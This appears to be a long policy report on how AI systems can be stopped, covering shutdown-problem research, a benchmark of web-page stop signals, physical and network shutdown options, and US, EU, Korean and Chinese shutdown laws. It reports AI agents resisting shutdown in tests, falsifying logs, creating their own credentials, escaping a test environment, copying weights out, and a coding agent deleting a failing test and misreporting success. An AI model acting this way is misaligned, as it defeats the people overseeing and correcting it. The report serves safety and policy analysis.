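| Defer to a person who errs at rate *e* | 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e* |

Deferring to a faultless person is best because the person blocks the action only when it is bad. A person who makes mistakes will block some good actions and allow some bad ones, which reduces the advantage of deferring. Deferring beats acting as long as 6 − 10*e* is greater than 2, so the person's error rate, *e*, must be below 0.4. A tired engineer who is wrong 30 per cent of the time is therefore still worth consulting.

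The main weakness is that the robot becomes less willing to defer as it grows more confident. If the action is good with probability *p*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, so deferring is better only while *e* is below 1 − *p*. A robot that is 99 per cent sure will defer only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. If its confidence is misplaced, it will override people when they are right.

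Uncertainty may not be enough either. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that a system might not value learning what people prefer, or might not expect their decisions to reveal it. Conitzer raises the more practical difficulty that people must be able to judge whether a system should be off and then act on that judgement. They may be tempted to keep it running because it is useful.

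### Learning from interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied systems that learn by trial and error. Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. If fetching earns 10 points, sorting earns 6, and rain interrupts half the trips outside, the robot averages 5 points per trip. It therefore learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather it went out. In other cases, a robot might learn to disable the button or to seek interruptions.

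Some learning methods avoid this by scoring an action on the best results that could follow from it, even if a person interrupted the robot and made it do something else. The robot therefore still values trips outside at 10 points. Orseau and Armstrong showed that one common method, Q-learning, already avoids the problem and that they could adapt another to avoid it.

This prevents a bad lesson that a system might learn from interruptions, but the result is narrow. A system that learns as if interruptions didn't happen has no reason to keep the button working. The result also covers only what a system learns from being interrupted, and a model trained on thousands of books may already have learned from them what an off-switch does.

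### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets a more demanding standard. A corrigible system lets its overseers correct it and shut it down. It should also not deceive them, should repair or report broken safety measures, and should pass these dispositions on to any system it builds.

Soares and colleagues then looked for an objective that would produce such behaviour. A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a system gets 10 points for finishing its task. If it gets 4 points for shutting down when the button is pressed, it gains 6 by preventing the press. If it gets 15, it gains 5 by provoking someone to press it. If it gets exactly 10, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to give up even a tenth of a point to repair a broken button. They found no objective that met all their requirements, and this is still the main objection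 to treating corrigibility as something developers can simply install.

Even a very large penalty for resisting a stop command doesn't guarantee that a system will obey. If the penalty is 1,000 points, the system still gains by resisting whenever it expects a reward of more than 1,000. Perez reports that Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon proved in 2025 that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward, so a designer must instead rank the stop command above every other objective. But a system that puts every stop command first may also obey a forged one, as one agent did when it shut itself down for a stranger using its owner's name.

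In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2025) explains why these incentives are so hard to avoid. He proves three theorems showing that agents which meet fairly modest conditions will often try to prevent the button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. Patience makes this worse. Suppose an agent earns one point a day for as long as it runs. If it values each day half as much as the day before, running forever is worth 2 points, so it would give up at most 2 points to block the button. If it values each day 99 per cent as much as the day before, running forever is worth 100 points, so it would give up as many as 100.

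The theorems describe agents with orderly, stable preferences, which today's language models may not have. But developers have a commercial reason to build agents that fit the theorems better, because patience and the ability to distinguish between options also make an agent useful. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run. Such an agent wouldn't give anything up to delay its shutdown, but nobody has shown that training can reliably produce this lack of preference in a highly capable system.

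### A system that aims to be switched off

Conitzer proposes making shutdown the system's main goal and useful work its secondary goal. He develops similar ideas from earlier researchers into a design with two nested sandboxes. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a button just outside it that shuts the system down. The outer one is as strong as the developer can make it.

A system designed to seek shutdown does its assigned work if it is too weak to reach the shutdown button. If it has dangerous abilities, it can break out of the inner sandbox, press the button and shut itself down. For example, to guard against unrestricted internet access, the developer could set up a public web page that triggers the shutdown when the system visits it. OpenAI's agents reached the open internet in July. Under this design, one page visit could have ended the incident if the agents had really been pursuing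 shutdown.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers who used this design would never create a dangerous system, but it rests on four strong assumptions:

- Every dangerous set of abilities has a weaker version that is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system at that intermediate level before they build a stronger one.
- The system goes straight to the button and does nothing else on the way.
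- Developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer acknowledges how each assumption could fail. A system might first launch other AI systems to make sure that its shutdown succeeds. It might also work obediently for years until hospitals and utilities depend on it, and then find a way to the button. The last assumption seems the most doubtful, because a company that loses a valuable system this way can strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. OpenAI resumed testing two days after its alarm of 5 July, and Conitzer's design would not prevent a developer from doing the same.

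### Testing without cooperation

Perez reports that in controlled tests, models from several companies have interfered with attempts to shut them down, sometimes against explicit instructions. The scenarios were artificial, and nobody knows how common such behaviour would be in ordinary use. He concludes that a stop must rely on controls the agent can't alter, disable or get around. Switching off a well-behaved model in a drill doesn't test those controls. A more informative drill would have security staff play a hostile agent, with the same accounts and network access as a real agent, and try to keep a copy running.

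A website owner under attack from someone else's agent has no access to the agent's servers or credentials. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether text on a web page could make such an agent stop. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 malicious requests covering eight kinds of harm, such as harassment and collecting personal data. They gave the requests to agents built on five models, including GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3 and a version of Qwen with its safety training removed. The stop signal always appeared on the second page the agent visited, so the results show how often agents obeyed the signal once they had received it.

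The study compared four signals: a direct command to stop, a legal notice citing computer-crime laws, a string of characters optimised against a different model, and a text that a search program selected for persuading models that their task was illegitimate. The halting rates below are averages over 13 combinations of model and agent type, excluding runs in which the agent had already refused. The last column shows how GPT-5.2 agents did on 250 harmless tasks.

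| Signal | Malicious agents halted | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.7% |
| Selected text | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Results varied widely around the averages. The selected text halted 98.1 per cent of runs by a Grok-4.3 agent that could also see images. Across all the signals, the rate was 46 per cent for GPT-5.2 but 9 per cent for Google's Gemma4. The selected text worked only 16.4 per cent of the time when the operator had told the agent in advance to ignore such signals, as a malicious operator presumably would. The legal notice had almost no effect on the model without safety training.

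Even the best result is poor by the standards of emergency equipment. If fifty agents each had an independent 98.1 per cent chance of halting, the chance that all fifty would halt is only 39 per cent. Lee and colleagues ran each combination once and tested only agents that browse the web, so the exact rates are uncertain. The signal would probably work less well on real websites, because some agents would never load or read the part of the page that holds it.

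The effect on harmless agents may be the bigger obstacle. Suppose 1,000 GPT-5.2 agents visit an online shop and one is malicious. On these figures, the selected text would have about an even chance of halting the malicious agent and would spoil about 570 legitimate tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the signal only where most harm occurs, such as pages for payment or bulk data export. That would spare most customers but would not stop a malicious agent that never opens those pages.

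## When the developer cannot or will not stop it

In case C, where an agent runs on a licensed or stolen copy of a model, nothing the developer does to its own service will stop the agent. Someone has to act on the machines running it, or on the building, network or power supply those machines depend on.

The Brown University white paper of October 2026 arranges the possible responses in six escalating steps. Colgan and colleagues put cutting the power last because it is the least precise and most costly.

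| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm running the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud company | The agent holds credentials nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on hardware the developer doesn't control |
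| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Carriers, internet exchanges, data-centre operator | One missed connection may be enough, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the agent uses computing power abroad |

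The licensed cyber agent in their version of case C defeats the first three rungs because it falsifies its logs, creates its own credentials, and runs under a licence that gives the developer no control. Nobody has a complete list of the credentials because the agent creates them under the firm's verified billing account. Meanwhile, it extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than its victims' defenders. The remaining place to intervene is the colocation data centre, a building that houses equipment for many companies, where the firm leases its computing capacity.

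Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why officials might consider cutting the power. The developer may refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or may be unable to act. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people who would order the stop. Multiplying the four probabilities together, as if they were independent, would therefore badly understate the chance of all four happening at once.

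### Finding the machines

Barnett and colleagues point out that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. A single running copy of an AI model is far easier to hide than a training run because it needs much less computation.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Producing an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a model has 500 billion parameters, which fill about a terabyte, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10<sup>15</sup>, so the developer could have produced 45 billion answers with the same computation.

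Memory sets the minimum amount of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 13 chips, and in practice the model would probably run on two standard servers with eight chips each. Those 16 chips would draw about 11 kilowatts, too little to notice in the electricity bill of a 30-megawatt data centre.

Investigators can trace a licensed copy through business records, because the developer knows which firm holds the licence and the firm's landlord knows which cabinets (locked server racks) it rents. A stolen copy leaves only network traffic, which the agent can send through rented machines in other countries. Investigators who seize the computer that attacked a hospital may find a small program that was sending requests to a model running elsewhere. Invoices also help less if the agent is using computing power that somebody else pays for. Fortune reported in March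 2026 that a Chinese AI agent had secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

### Shutting down the machines on site

Once investigators have the address, the data-centre operator is the best party to ask for a shutdown. In a colocation building, the operator can usually cut power to one customer's cabinet while a hospital or bank in the next cabinet stays online. The switch sits between the machines and the building's batteries and generators, so backup power can't keep the machines running.

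The operator may hesitate to break its contract with a customer, or nobody may answer the phone at the weekend. If the operator refuses, officials need a court order. Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown when private firms won't act voluntarily.

Closing one building may not stop an agent running in a large cloud data centre, because its work could move to another. Data centres already shift work between regions for commercial reasons, according to the University of Chicago. A paper it describes looked at 200 hours when the grid in northern Illinois was under stress, and in 198 of them at least one other region could have taken the work. The order should therefore cover the customer's whole account as well as the building.

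### Disconnecting it from the network

An agent cut off from the network can't reach its victims or copy itself elsewhere, even if the model keeps running. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance in August advising that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and interrupt the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*.

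A cooperative data-centre operator can unplug one customer's cables. Without the operator's help, officials have to reach every company that carries traffic into the building. Suppose the site has four internet carriers, private links to two cloud companies and a satellite terminal. Officials would need seven separate disconnections, and cutting the carriers' lines would also take every other customer in the building offline. If they missed the satellite terminal, the agent could probably still send commands to machines it had already compromised, because commands need very little bandwidth.

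### Cutting off the electricity

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Virginia has had several events of the kind they cite, in which data centres left the grid and kept running on backup power.

In July 2024, after a lightning arrester failed on the Virginia grid, data centres switched to backup power, removing more than a gigawatt of demand, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid*. In February 2025 about 40 data centres in the state did the same after a fault on a high-voltage line, the investment blog Awesome Capital (2026) reports. A later line failure near Washington caused a larger drop, which ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* puts at 3.1 gigawatts in about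 30 seconds.

In these cases, the data centres' own controls switched to backup power to protect the equipment from voltage disturbances, and nobody was trying to stop a computer. But if officials deliberately cut the grid connection, the same batteries and diesel generators would keep the servers running. If a site had two days' fuel, the agent could run for two more days, or longer if lorries brought more. Officials could send somebody inside to turn off the generators, but that person could just as well turn off the servers. Cutting the grid connection is therefore useful mainly when nobody can get into the building.

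Some new sites will hardly use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that would rely mainly on their own power. Even losing that supply may not stop the computers. A small off-grid data centre in Virginia ran on diesel when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours.

A mass disconnection could also damage the grid, because supply and demand have to stay balanced. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) explains that when large users disconnect suddenly, voltage and frequency can leave their safe range and force other equipment to disconnect too. The two Virginia events that the Union of Concerned Scientists discusses caused flickering lights and strange refrigerator noises, but no major damage. Disconnecting a single 30-megawatt site would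 cause a much smaller disturbance. Officials would have to disconnect all of a region's data centres in stages, which would give an agent time to move.

During a winter storm in January 2026, the US Energy Secretary authorised three grid operators to issue instructions to data centres (Luke and Harrison, 2026). That was a response to high electricity demand. But Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough. They also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

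### Copies that nobody can recall

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and after that no one can reliably take the model back. In an early case in 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests, but people went on sharing and modifying the copies.

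Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9 per cent of them delete it after a recall. A hundred copies remain, and any one of them could be used to supply everybody again. The people who ignore the recall are likely to include those who most want to misuse the model.

A recall can still reduce use. Hosting sites can remove the files, and cloud companies can stop offering the model and refuse to run it for customers. Many users would lose access, particularly those who can't afford suitable hardware. Cloud companies could search for the published files by their digital fingerprints, but changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so a simple search would miss copies that users have adapted.

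Licensed copies are easier to recall than published ones, because the developer knows who has them and can use the contract to require licensees to delete their copies and allow inspections. The firm in the Brown example might comply at once if it knew what its agent was doing. Someone who stole a copy has no reason to cooperate, but the developer can still warn cloud companies and help investigators recognise the model's output.

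Personal computers add to the problem. Users can often compress a model by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, usually with some loss of quality. The terabyte then shrinks to 250 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a few very expensive desktop computers, although the model would run slowly. Barnett and colleagues hope that governments can exempt consumer machines from monitoring, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread. In that case, authorities would have to watch ordinary people's computers, a far greater intrusion than inspecting data centres.

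The time gained by shutting down a leading closed model depends partly on how far open models lag behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated the gap at about a year in 2024 and about three months on average in October 2025. These estimates rest largely on benchmark scores, and the gap in a particular dangerous skill, such as hacking, could be longer or shorter. If the later estimate is about right, shutting down a closed model because of what it can do would delay public access to similar abilities by only about three months.

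Most of the useful controls therefore have to come before release. Barnett and colleagues judge that access through a controlled service and limits on open publication are technically ready. A leaked copy would be less useful if the model ran only on particular hardware or could not be retrained for dangerous purposes, but they give both of these safeguards their lowest readiness rating.

### Shutting down the internet

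Closing a single building would not stop an AI system that had spread to thousands of machines in many countries. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compares a universal AI switch to shutting down the internet globally and considers it nearly impossible today. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the US research institute RAND, examines how a global internet shutdown might work. It assumes that a rogue AI is spreading worldwide and threatens catastrophe, and it considers only measures that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

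| Measure | Likely effect on the AI | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw internet routes | Isolates most networks, if nearly all the largest carriers take part | Severe disruption of payments, public safety and industrial controls |
| Shut down the domain name system | Little at first, and perhaps little later | Most websites become unreachable after about a day |
| Disconnect major exchanges and cables | Slows traffic and may isolate some regions | Severe disruption, with repairs needed afterwards |
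| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons | Unknown for shielded machines | Massive damage to power grids, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Software that fights the AI | Speculative | Smaller, unless people lose control of the software too |

The internet consists of separately run networks whose routers exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. If all the largest carriers withdrew their routes at the same time, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those carriers are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might detect and reverse the change. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

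Shutting down the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, wouldn't disconnect an AI that had saved the addresses it needed. The system looks like an easier target because it depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. But those servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other computers store recent results, so names would keep working for a while.

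The physical network has more than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would carry some of the rest. He judges it impossible to physically disconnect the whole network in any useful time.

A regional internet shutdown is more practical than a global one. In January 2011 Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country's networks dropped out of the global routing system within minutes. One provider, Noor, stayed online for several more days. The OECD estimated the direct cost of the five-day shutdown at $90 million. A similar order might contain an AI system that was still inside one country, but the system could get out through a single exempt provider.

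All these measures contain the AI but leave its copies in place. People would then have to find and delete the copies without using the internet to coordinate. Reconnecting too early would let any surviving copy spread again, and officials might have no way to tell when reconnecting was safe.

### Destroying hardware or sending software after it

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire, enough to destroy some small components. A windowless building with metal walls would cut the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside. Data centres may offer similar protection, so the weapon might do more harm to the surrounding power grid than to the computers.

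Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers would probably interpret the detonations as the start of a nuclear attack and might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Where officials can identify specific targets, he expects alternatives such as cutting power to a group of data centres to do less harm.

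Vermeer also considers two kinds of software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue system and delete it. Governments could set aside whole data centres for the hunter, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures, but a hunter that people could fully control might be too restricted to succeed. The vermin would ideally have a kill switch too, but the rogue AI might discover and use it.

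Gruetzemacher concludes that governments should concentrate on prevention and on coordinating their responses before a crisis. He separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing immediately in resilience, to restrict what an AI could attack. This is better preparation than an internet shutdown, because stronger defences at hospitals and utilities would also protect against human attackers.

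### When a physical stop would still help

Many of these cases depend on speed. Colgan and colleagues warn that shutting down an agent is unlikely to work if it can establish itself on other machines faster than people can detect it and order the shutdown. In the Brown example, suppose investigators need two days to trace the agent to a cabinet and a judge needs another day to approve the order. With a fast connection, the agent could copy its weights out within hours, though it would also need about 16 suitable chips at the destination.

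Officials can improve their chances by taking reversible steps first. If the data-centre operator agreed on the first day to limit the cabinet's outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, copying a terabyte would take more than nine days, which would give the court time to act. The operator and the investigators would need to arrange this by phone or in person, because an agent inside the firm's systems might read the firm's email and leave before the limit took effect. This plan assumes that the agent hasn't already stored a copy of itself elsewhere.

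A physical stop can be worthwhile even if some copies survive. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 copies in one data centre and ten on scattered machines. Closing the data centre removes 99 per cent of its capacity. If the remaining copies doubled every ten minutes, the agent would recover in a little over an hour, and the shutdown would achieve almost nothing. If they doubled every week, recovery would take almost seven weeks, which would give victims time to replace their credentials and fix the weaknesses that let the agent in. The slower rate is more plausible for a large model, because a thousand copies need some 16,000 chips, which are hard to obtain unnoticed.

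The harm also has to depend on the machines that officials can switch off. Closing a data centre would halt the fraudulent consulting invoices in the Brown example, because the agent has to keep sending them, but it wouldn't stop ordinary malicious software that the agent had already installed in a hospital. The damage that the shutdown does to other customers also has to be smaller than the damage from the agent, which is much more likely if officials shut down one cabinet rather than a whole region.

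A regulator could prepare for this before a data centre opens. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests requiring physical shutdown mechanisms and regulating attempts to avoid grid-based controls by generating power privately. For case C, a suitable mechanism would cut power to one customer's machines downstream of the batteries and generators. A person in the building should be able to operate it by hand, in case the agent has taken over the control software.

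## Who may order a shutdown at home

Officials who have found a dangerous model and have a working switch still need legal authority to use it. As of early December 2026, no American law written for AI lets an official order a developer to shut down a running model. The European Commission can have a general-purpose model taken off the market, but no emergency timetable applies. Korean agencies have had the power to order emergency shutdowns since 2020, but little has been set up to carry them out.

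The table compares five powers, two of them only proposals.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (US) | California's recommendations | EU AI Act, Article 93 | Korea's informatization act, Article 60 | China's 2023 and 2026 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill in a House committee | Draft legislation | In force | In force | In force |
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | State officials | European Commission | Head of any central agency | Several regulators |
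| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophe, or serious risk of loss of control | The Commission finds it "necessary and appropriate" | Imminent harm to life or body | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances |
| Against whom | The largest AI companies | Large developers | Providers of general-purpose models | Developers, providers or users | Providers of the service |
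| How fast | No deadline | Order takes effect at once | No emergency timetable | No deadline | Usually after warnings and time to correct |
| Review | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | Courts, while the order stands | EU courts | Recipient may refuse for good cause | Ordinary administrative law |
| Who permits restart | Not stated | The state, once the danger has passed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

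### The AI Kill Switch Act

Perez describes H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it. The Secretary of Homeland Security would exercise the power through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency.

The text before the U.S. Congress sets tests for both the system and the company. The computing power used to develop the system must be worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must operate the system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a hosted or similar service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that supply a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial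 use are exempt.

The revenue test may miss new models. If each model counts as a separate technology, a new model has no revenue from the previous year. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025, and on this reading the bill wouldn't have covered it in 2026. Treating all Claude models as one technology would avoid the problem. The Secretary could settle this by rule, since the bill requires new definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter.

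The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It only tells the Secretary to consider requiring throttling and the rest of the graduated response, although the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents throttling as a requirement.

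The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
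- A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The damage thresholds are lower than those in California's SB 53, which sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 deaths or $1 billion in theft or damage, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Only one of the four kinds requires harm. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program keeps failing and tells the customer that everything passed. It has arguably pursued an unintended goal, and if it also hid the deletion from a monitor, it has concealed an action. The company would have 15 days to report this, and the Secretary could issue an order, which would have to be proportionate.

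But the trigger is also too narrow, because the incident must already have happened. The bill mentions "credible risk" only in the part about graduated responses, not in the part that gives the Secretary emergency power. Theft of the weights by a human isn't on the list of incidents either. The definition of loss of control covers unauthorised access to the weights only when the system itself gains it.

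### Deadlines, appeals and restarts

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill sets no deadline for this consultation or for the stop itself. It requires the company to save the weights and records, notify users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable". The department must then verify the confirmation by audit, inspection or similar means. This is better than the EU's rules, under which nobody has to confirm that a system has stopped.

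A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and failure to answer counts as a refusal, so the company could wait up to seven days after the order for a decision. The company may also seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

The bill doesn't specify when an order ends or what a company must prove before restarting the model. In practice, a company that had fixed the fault would have to persuade the Secretary or a court, and the 48-hour window for asking the Secretary might close long before the repair was ready.

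Defying an order can bring fines of up to $20 million a day, but the department has to give notice and offer a hearing first. The Secretary may also refer a violation that is "about to occur" to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for relief. In an emergency, this could matter more than the fines, because a judge's order backed by the threat of contempt could take effect faster. The bill also forgives trivial violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

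### Trying the bill on cases A, B and C

In case A, where a cooperative developer runs its model in three countries, the bill would work reasonably well after a covered incident. The order would go to the right party, the developer, which can carry it out. The bill requires the developer to be able to stop inference, with no territorial limit, but it expressly mentions action abroad only for investigations, "consistent with applicable law". It leaves open whether an order to an American company covers its servers in other countries.

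Case B, where a developer's own agents misbehave during testing, falls under an exclusion. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws). The exclusion makes sense because developers ought to test whether a model would resist shutdown, and they would do less of this testing if every model that resisted set off a federal emergency. But the July break-in at Hugging Face began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

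A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's production servers were not one. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the run was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. An added clause that ends the exclusion as soon as a system under test affects outside machines would settle the argument.

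Even if the bill had applied, the reporting deadline would have come too late. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August. By then the attack had been over for three weeks, and OpenAI had shut down the last remaining version of the model six days earlier.

The bill does least in case C, where the agent runs on a licensed or stolen copy. The developer is covered but can't reach the machines. The mid-sized firm that licensed the weights probably earns less than $500 million from them, and it runs the agent for itself rather than offering it to others. A thief won't comply with an order. Perez notes that none of the bill's measures covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, so the Secretary couldn't turn to the data-centre operator instead.

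It is doubtful that the bill addresses the problems caused by either the June or the July incident, though Lieu's office says it addresses both. In June the government pointed to a known way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models and disclosed no specific finding of harm. On those facts, none of the four kinds of incident the bill covers had clearly occurred.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which may be friendlier to the bill. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. But before the election President Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What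 Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone is present, so the bill would still need many Republican votes.

### A switch that only the company may use

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The company would decide when to use it, and the government would have no power to do so.

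On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused, saying another study could cause more delay.

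Kennedy's design requires a switch but leaves the decision to use it to the company, which removes the danger that officials will abuse it. However, it would have changed little in July. OpenAI could have stopped its test runs at any time, but its staff let them continue after the alarm of 27 June, and the design would not have prevented that mistake.

### California's order and what came of it

State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom issued on 18 September, gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, but created no power to order a shutdown. The recommendations were to cover a kill switch for frontier models that an independent organisation would keep checking. The federal bill, by contrast, provides for an audit only after an emergency order. California's checks could not begin soon, however, because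 its order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria that such organisations must meet.

The recommendations go beyond requiring a switch and would let state officials order a halt if strong evidence showed that a catastrophe was close or that people were in serious danger of losing control of the model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate.

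This design is better than the federal bill's in at least two ways. Officials could act on a threat before any incident occurs, and someone would have a duty to end the order. The restart rule is still weak, because an imminent danger may pass only while the model is off. Without a requirement to find and fix the cause, a developer could restart the model with the same fault.

The state would use the power when a company refuses to contain its own system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wants large developers to show they can shut down their models, and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. If the shorter deadline had applied to OpenAI in July, its report would have been due on the 22nd, while versions of the model were still running.

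SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied the shutdown requirement to operators of large computing clusters as well as developers. A similar rule would help in case C if the licensed copy ran on a large enough cluster, because the operator could shut it down even though the developer can't.

Newsom has since drafted legislation and wants it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office, Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Lawmakers can introduce new bills from 7 December. But as introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could block the 48-hour rule and the independent checks, though the bill doesn't clearly cover a shutdown power. One of its two sponsors has since proposed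 letting states keep stricter laws, and Lieu says he would reject any federal standard that prevents them from doing so.

### Stretching older American powers

Without a statute, an American president facing a runaway model would have to find authority in laws written for other emergencies. The June order relied on export controls, which concern foreign access. An executive order signed a week earlier divided AI security tasks among five officials without naming a lead, and Perez notes that none of the five was involved when the government acted against Anthropic's models.

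| Power | What it was written for | Difficulty in stopping a model |
|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 706 | Closing wire communication facilities in war or under threat of war | Needs a presidential proclamation, and a data centre may not count as such a facility |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking foreign transactions and property | The threat must come substantially from abroad |
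| Defense Production Act | Putting defence orders first and allocating scarce resources | Congress designed it to get things produced |
| CISA emergency directives | Securing federal computer systems | They bind civilian federal agencies, not AI developers |
| Court injunctions | Ending unlawful conduct | Someone has to identify the unlawful conduct and persuade a judge |

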